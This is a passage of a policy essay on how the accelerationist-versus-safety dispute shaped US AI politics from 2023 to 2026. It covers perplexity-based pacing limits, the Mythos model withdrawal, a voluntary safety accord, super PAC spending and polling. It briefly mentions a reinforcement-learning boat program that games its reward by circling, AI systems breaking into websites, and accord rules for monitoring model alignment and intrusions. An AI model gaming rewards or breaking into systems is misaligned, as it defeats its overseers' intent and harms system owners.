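- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. It would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

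None of these has become law. The Senate draft would go further than SB 1047 in one respect, because under SB 1047 California would have had to ask a court to stop a release. An accelerationist who wanted federal pre-emption to avoid SB 1047 could end up with a stricter federal law.

Pre-emption also fits badly with premise 3. Jezos and bayeslord want many communities to try different rules and copy the ones that work, and the fifty states are the nearest thing America has to that. The best reply is that a developer won't train a separate model for each state, so in practice the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone. That problem is real, but it is smaller while California, New York and Illinois require much the same thing. Without premise 3, the accelerationist case for pre-emption rests on premise 6 and holds only if the federal rules turn out lighter than the state ones.

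Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes one alternative as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would set minimum national rules and let states pass stricter ones.

### Data centres and power

Many of the people who disagree about SB 1047 agree that data centres and power lines should get permits faster. The Trump administration and accelerationists both want this, and Anthropic asked for it in 2025. Much of the opposition to building them comes from people who have no view on superintelligence. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes, and residents worry about their bills, their water and the noise. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

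Someone who accepts premises 1 and 4 will count the extra power as progress in itself, but a tiny amount of it. A hundred gigawatts of new data centres would raise humanity's energy use by about 0.5 per cent and its Kardashev score by about 0.0002. The practical argument is better and depends on premise 6, because developers need computing power to build AI quickly. If premise 6 is wrong, new power stations are still useful for heating homes and charging cars, but there is much less reason to rush to build data centres.

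Safety researchers have reasons both to oppose and to support building large data centers. More chips speed up AI progress and leave less time to prepare. But inspectors could more easily check an agreement if the chips were in a few enormous buildings than if companies had scattered them around the world.

### Agreed limits on capability

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure the pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

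perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

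Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that each company demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

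Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls the perplexity score an excellent research tool, but thinks that a limit based on it would need other rules to make up for its drawbacks. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, so it does not reflect what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, the method by which OpenAI's boat-racing program learned to go in circles. A limit on the first stage might therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

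Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game the score. For example, a company could build an excellent model that always gives the letter Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite, and the model would meet any minimum the law set. Auditors would catch this trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones.

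Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause. Suppose that each year, new methods double what a company can get from the same chips. When a two-year limit ended, companies could make a fourfold jump at once, and a thief who stole the methods could make it sooner. They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply, because even a temporary delay buys time. They would like it much more if it also restricted new training methods.

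Amodei went further on the same day as Altman and Brockman. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, but asks for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh, the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new generation of models took four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent and a 90-day wait by 75 per cent. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security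 and alignment.

Accelerationists reject such limits because of premise 2, that whoever ignores them will win. Altman and Brockman start from nearly the same thought, but they want shared rules because a company that is careful alone falls behind. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Competition is therefore a reason to adopt a limit if rivals can't break it, and otherwise a reason to reject it. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can create a limit that rivals can't break, and a proposal that gives no one the job of checking compliance and sets no penalty does little to settle this.

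This is also the policy where premises 4 and 5 matter most. Supporters of the moderate version could accept an effective limit if it made people safer without too many drawbacks, but supporters of the strong version could not, because the limit is meant to stop machines from outgrowing human control.

### People who fit neither camp

The communications scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doesn't trust the companies on either side. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products could greatly benefit the leader, which is a good reason to have someone other than the companies enforce it.

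The companies and their owners are also inconsistent. Musk supported SB 1047 and responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, while his company xAI is challenging a state AI law in court. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. The inconsistency comes partly from self-interest and partly from people changing their minds as the models improved.

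Nearly everyone involved says they fear concentrated power. OpenAI writes that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", a view Verdon could endorse. He worries most about governments, while many safety researchers fear that no one, not even a government, could control the winner of an unregulated race. Both dangers could be real, and reducing one may increase the other.

Open-weight models split the political right. Verdon wants anyone to be able to download powerful AI so that no company or state controls it. The safety objection is that nobody can recall a model once it is released, which matters more as models become more capable. Both arguments apply to models from any country, but national security conservatives are mainly concerned that the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American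 companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

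By premise 3, Airbnb acted as a company in a market should when it picked the best product for the price. A security conservative can reply that buyers may ignore a risk that falls on the whole country. Safety researchers make the same kind of argument for testing. An accelerationist can support American open models, but must either oppose any wider ban on Chinese ones or admit that the government sometimes needs to overrule the market.

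The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to be slow because people and organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI.

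If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both sides put too much weight on how fast the best AI models improve. If a hospital takes five years to change how it works, getting a better model six months sooner won't save many more patients, and delaying that model won't cause many more deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to aim mainly at resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm.

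Their argument is more convincing about benefits than about attacks. A bank may need years to trust an AI agent with its accounts, but a thief can use one to break in immediately. That is a reason to start building defences early, which Buterin's d/acc also supports, although their case doesn't depend on his worries about superintelligence.

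## How the dispute entered American politics, 2023 to 2026

Politicians took up the vocabulary of the AI dispute far more readily than the philosophy behind it. At the start of 2023, "doomer", "decel" and "accelerationist" were mostly words that people interested in AI used about each other online. By the autumn of 2026, the president's advisers were calling supporters of AI regulation doomers, and reporters were calling the president an accelerationist.

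### How the labels spread

In politics, "accelerationist" now means anyone who wants companies to develop AI quickly under few rules, which is much vaguer than anything Land or Verdon meant. "Doomer" used to mean someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone, but opponents now apply it to people who only want compulsory safety tests. "Decel" is still mainly Silicon Valley slang.

The labels reached a general audience during a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, so many journalists described the crisis as a battle between people who feared AI and people who wanted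 to speed up its development. The Economist called the two camps "doomers" and "boomers".

A disagreement over AI safety was a poor explanation for the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, had called for slower AI development, but he said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust. Former board member Helen Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misled it about the company's safety processes, so safety was a factor. But the crisis left many investors believing that a few effective altruists had almost destroyed a company worth more than $80 billion.

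On 2 December, the day after Forbes revealed who Beff Jezos was, President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, criticised the movement at a defence conference in California. She described a Silicon Valley attitude of "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration", and said, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous". The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* quotes her words to attack them.

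At the same event, Raimondo, who did not oppose American AI, asked Congress for more money to keep advanced chips out of China (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Her critic in The National Interest also cited China, but to oppose controls, replying that if AI really was so dangerous, it was all the more important for America to stay ahead.

In 2024 the two parties began to take sides. Biden had signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Republicans promised to repeal it in their July 2024 platform. The same month, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, citing policy on AI, cryptocurrency and taxes. Andreessen later said that Biden's officials had told him not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would work closely with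 a few big companies and control the technology through them.

The candidates' supporters didn't divide neatly into accelerationists and doomers. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he supported SB 1047, but he became the largest donor to Trump's side.

### Vance in Paris and the Action Plan

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments at an international AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill a new industry. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

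Accelerationists liked the speech, but Vance also said that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. This view is close to the moderate version of e/acc, and it contradicts premise 5, that replacement by AI successors would count as success.

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with the stated aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. Its more than 90 proposals included cutting federal rules, speeding up permits for data centres and supporting exports of American AI. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, as Verdon and Andreessen wanted.

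The plan was more favorable to safety research than Vance's speech had suggested. It recommended more work on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of leading models for national security risks. Someone worried about misalignment could support those recommendations while rejecting the rest of the plan.

David Sacks, an investor who co-hosts the technology podcast "All-In", was Trump's chief AI adviser that year. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Sacks helped build a policy of moving fast, removing regulation, and treating China rather than catastrophe as the main threat. Trump also hired Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, as an AI adviser.

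### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic's Mythos model was the first serious challenge to this policy. It was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic released it only to selected partners, such as banks and big technology companies. In May 2026 the White House began to consider reviewing the most advanced models before release.

A draft order, which Politico published on 22 May, would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release. PPC Land reports that Trump was due to sign it in late May but postponed it after objections from Sacks and others in the industry. They argued that three months was a very long time in AI and that China would use it to catch up.

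Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The review period was now 30 days, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* found few other substantive changes. Two officials told WIRED that senior aides had persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a policy indefinitely. The order set up a voluntary framework and stated that it did not create a licensing system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised it, according to Fortune (2026).

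For a company that releases a new generation of models every four months, the change cut the wait from three months of each cycle to one, so Sacks was right that the first draft could have slowed companies down a great deal. But a month may not be long enough for a review to find problems.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July after working with the government on the models' security. OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and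 considers the result a licensing system in practice.

Officials went through the voluntary framework with the companies in August but still refused to publish it. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that America could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

### September 2026

The most public quarrel began when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and called for a pause in AI development. His warnings reached Washington by about 9 September. Amodei of Anthropic and Altman of OpenAI then called for a slower pace too. The administration and its allies responded quickly:

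- On 11 September the hosts of "All-In" spent much of an episode presenting the alarm as an organised "doomer" campaign.
- On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at the podcast's conference. "The robots will not be taking over", he said, and he called the whole idea "a hoax".
- By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Trump had compared fear of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia.
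- On the weekend of 19 and 20 September he announced that he would appoint a new AI czar.
- On 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The officials' main target was effective altruism, which most voters had never heard of. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, called it a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks said groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would hold America back. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

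Effective altruists made a convenient target. In a 2024 survey by an online forum for effective altruists, 70 per cent of respondents leaned left, and most were white, male and highly educated. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains that opponents of regulation hoped to discredit a widespread worry by tying it to a small and unusual group. But the worry doesn't depend on the group, because people can fear AI that hacks hospitals without having read any philosophy.

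### What the accord requires

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a 308-word accord on how to control it. The other signatories were Amodei, Huang, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. OpenAI's September pause in training was still in force when Brockman signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should have:

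- Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure it doesn't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

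The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits. But it creates no new legal requirements, while California can fine a company that breaks its own safety plan. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The accord also leaves the difficult judgements to the companies. If an auditor reports that a model's controls are weak, the board committee is supposed to have them fixed, but no official can stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

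Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that companies now produce new generations of models within weeks (ABC News, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*). Investors at a technology festival in San Francisco that week were delighted with the government's approach.

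### Campaign money

Both sides were also spending heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025, and NOTUS reported that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

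A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that the company has barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. This condition has limited effect if the gift frees other money for campaigning.

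| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules, set nationally | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Spending by its side up to late June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| New York's 12th District | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

The figures for late June come from Fortune (2026) and include smaller groups with similar aims. Although Leading the Future had raised more, the safety side had spent more by then.

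Most of the difference came from the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, about 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, helped to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an accelerationist.

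Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The cryptocurrency industry spent about twice as much. By July, AI industry sources had also given $42 million to Trump, out of $207 million in political contributions that Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* had tracked.

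### The midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Among competitive races, the AI industry spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her by Stan's count, or about $4.1 million by another. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

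By the next morning, the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the groups had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns in those races and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of this was crypto money, so the figures are weak evidence about AI alone.

In races where AI groups spent money, the results followed the candidates' party more closely than their positions on AI. In Alabama, Public First had spent $960,000 to help a Republican win his primary, and he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, who also lost. Most Republicans whom either side had supported in the closest races lost. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since 1945, so many of these Republicans would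 probably have lost even without the AI groups' spending.

Leading the Future can still point to many winners, but it spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its success rate is a poor measure of its influence. A group that gives $100,000 each to 50 candidates who are certain to win will have a perfect record without changing a single result, though it may gain some grateful allies. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that one crypto network's candidates won all 74 races with clear favourites and ten of 18 closer ones.

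Votes on data centres gave clearer evidence of public feeling, with voters rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. According to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), anger about data centres also helped Democrats in several important races. Opponents may be worried about their electricity bills and not about extinction, but their opposition is still a problem for accelerationists, who need the data centres.

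### What the polls found

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than accelerationists do, though poll results depend on the question asked. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 58 per cent said not far enough, and 21 per cent said too far.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent preferred the rules, including large majorities of both parties' supporters, and 9 per cent preferred speed.

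A 2026 survey of 2,035 adults for Politico produced a less lopsided result. It found that 44 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and nearly two-thirds wanted strict oversight by Congress, according to Particle.news' *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million as Polls Show Voter Distrust*. So some people who don't think AI is developing too fast still want Congress to oversee it strictly.

Only 9 per cent of people in that survey had heard of Leading the Future. Later in the year, another Politico poll found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini suggests that public hostility to AI grew during the campaign against effective altruism. The campaign evidently didn't remove the fear of AI, but the poll alone can't show that the campaign increased it, because there was also news in September of AI systems breaking into websites.

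These polls measure opinions about AI but don't show how many people would change their vote over it. Axios concluded in July that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Accelerationists can also reply, correctly, that the public has often feared technologies it later welcomed. But that is an argument against following public opinion, and a movement that makes it can't also claim to speak for the public.

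### Whether e/acc changed policy

Verdon said in 2026 that his side had won the fight against heavy regulation, at least for now. The policies resemble what he wanted. One can check whether the movement's philosophy influenced them by comparing its six premises with the reasons officials gave.

| Source | Main reasons for speed | Nearest premises |
|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, 2025 | New industries, more productive workers, American leadership | 3 and 6 |
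| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Race with rivals, growth, national security | 2 and 6 |
| Sacks on the 90-day review, 2026 | China would catch up while American companies waited | 2 and 6 |
| Trump, September 2026 | The danger is a hoax, and AI is the economy's "Golden Goose" | 6 |

No senior official appears to have argued in public that thermodynamics favours AI, that a civilisation should maximise its energy use, or that machines would be worthy successors to people. Trump reassured voters that "the robots will not be taking over". A believer in premise 5 would be unlikely to say this, because the strong version of e/acc holds that a takeover might be fine.

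The argument about China comes closest to the movement's ideas, because "accelerate or die" also means that whoever slows down will lose to whoever doesn't. But governments reasoned this way about battleships before the First World War and about missiles during the Cold War, so officials did not need to learn it from Jezos and bayeslord. Officials also apply it only to countries, while the movement extends it to genes, firms and machines.

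Showing that e/acc changed policy would take more specific evidence. Examples would be an official who describes changing their mind after reading the *Notes*, or a policy that e/acc recommends and that competition with China, the desire for growth and ordinary dislike of regulation can't explain. The Action Plan's support for open-weight models is the best candidate, because many security officials would rather keep powerful models secret. But the administration had another reason for this support, since Chinese companies were giving away good models and American companies could lose customers abroad if they offered nothing similar.

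There is much better evidence that people with accelerationist views changed policy. Sacks and his allies objected to a 90-day review, and Trump cut it to 30 days. Their access to Trump made this possible. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits. But their argument was about China, and Sacks would probably have made it even if no accelerationist had written about the will of the universe.

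Andreessen is the movement's most valuable ally. He called himself an e/acc supporter, named Beff Jezos as a patron saint in his manifesto and paid for much of Leading the Future. He also runs a firm that invests in AI companies, and such firms opposed regulation long before 2022. E/acc may have had a real effect through him if it made him somewhat more confident or outspoken, but that effect would be hard to measure.

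E/acc's clear contribution was language. Before 2023, an investor who opposed AI regulation could look like he was protecting his profits. E/acc let him present himself as part of a movement for progress and insult its opponents as "doomers". This worked quickly. Raimondo, a cabinet member, felt the need to answer the philosophy in her speech only 18 months after it began on Twitter. E/acc deserves only part of the credit for the language, because people were calling environmental pessimists "doomers" well before the movement existed.

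The government's actions also count against the idea that e/acc is in charge. The administration ordered a company to withdraw its best products, which a government that followed premise 3 would not have done. Officials set aside their dislike of regulation when they thought a model was a danger to national security.

### How the safety side made the quarrel worse

The accelerationists' opponents also helped polarise the debate. In March 2023, before most politicians had heard of e/acc, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that an international ban on large AI training runs should be enforceable by air strikes on data centres that broke it. He was describing how states would uphold a treaty, as they might with nuclear weapons, but the mention of air strikes made it easy to portray everyone worried about AI as an extremist. The open letter that month asked for a six-month pause. No pause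 followed and no disaster came, so critics of the letter could call the alarm false, although the signatories had not predicted a disaster within six months.

Anthropic's political spending added to the suspicion, because the company has given millions to people who campaign for the rules it wants on its own industry. In 2025, Sacks accused it of using fear to get regulations that would hurt its smaller rivals. This accusation fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly, because they mainly burden the biggest developers, including Anthropic. It is more plausible for licensing that only rich companies could afford. ABC News reported that some critics also thought Amodei and Altman were trying to impress investors before their companies sold shares to the public.

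The safety side's spending on Bores may have been its biggest political mistake. It spent about $15 million on one candidate in a district where his main rival had similar views, which made AI safety look like another wealthy interest trying to buy a seat. But Leading the Future had announced that it would make an example of Bores, and if nobody had defended him, other politicians might have become afraid to write AI safety laws.

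Anthropic and effective altruism also have more supporters among Democrats, which helps Republicans treat their warnings as partisan. Researchers inside AI companies now fear that talking about catastrophic risk will mark a person as an opponent of Trump. That association would hurt the safety cause, which needs votes from both parties, and it would be at odds with polls in which supporters of both parties want rules. Public First has tried to avoid it by supporting Republicans as well as Democrats.

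### The complaint about improvised control

Accelerationists have a better complaint about what the alarm led to. Verdon has long warned that frightened people would give the government power over AI and that officials would abuse it. In June 2026 the government used a law written for exports to remove two models from the market. It then negotiated later releases in private, under a framework it would not publish. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

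Secret rules are a problem even if every decision so far has been wise. Companies can't prepare for a test without knowing what it is, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Three months after the government withdrew Anthropic's models, Trump and his officials were publicly attacking people close to Anthropic. Nothing shows that politics influenced the June decision, but an administration with a grudge could use the same power against a critic, and outsiders couldn't prove it.

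Accelerationists share the blame for this. They had helped to defeat or weaken the alternatives, including SB 1047, Biden's reporting rules and the 90-day review. None was perfect, but companies could read and criticise the published text of each and, if it became law, challenge it in court. When Mythos alarmed the White House, the administration had no such system to use. A government without ordinary rules for a dangerous product still has emergency powers, and will probably use them if it is frightened enough.

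Many safety researchers also dislike the secret framework, because they want tests whose results outsiders can check and because a voluntary arrangement can end as soon as a company or a president loses interest. An accelerationist who wants to limit official power and a safety researcher who wants dependable tests could both prefer a short public law that specifies which models it covers, what the tests are and who may appeal. They would still disagree about how strict it should be.
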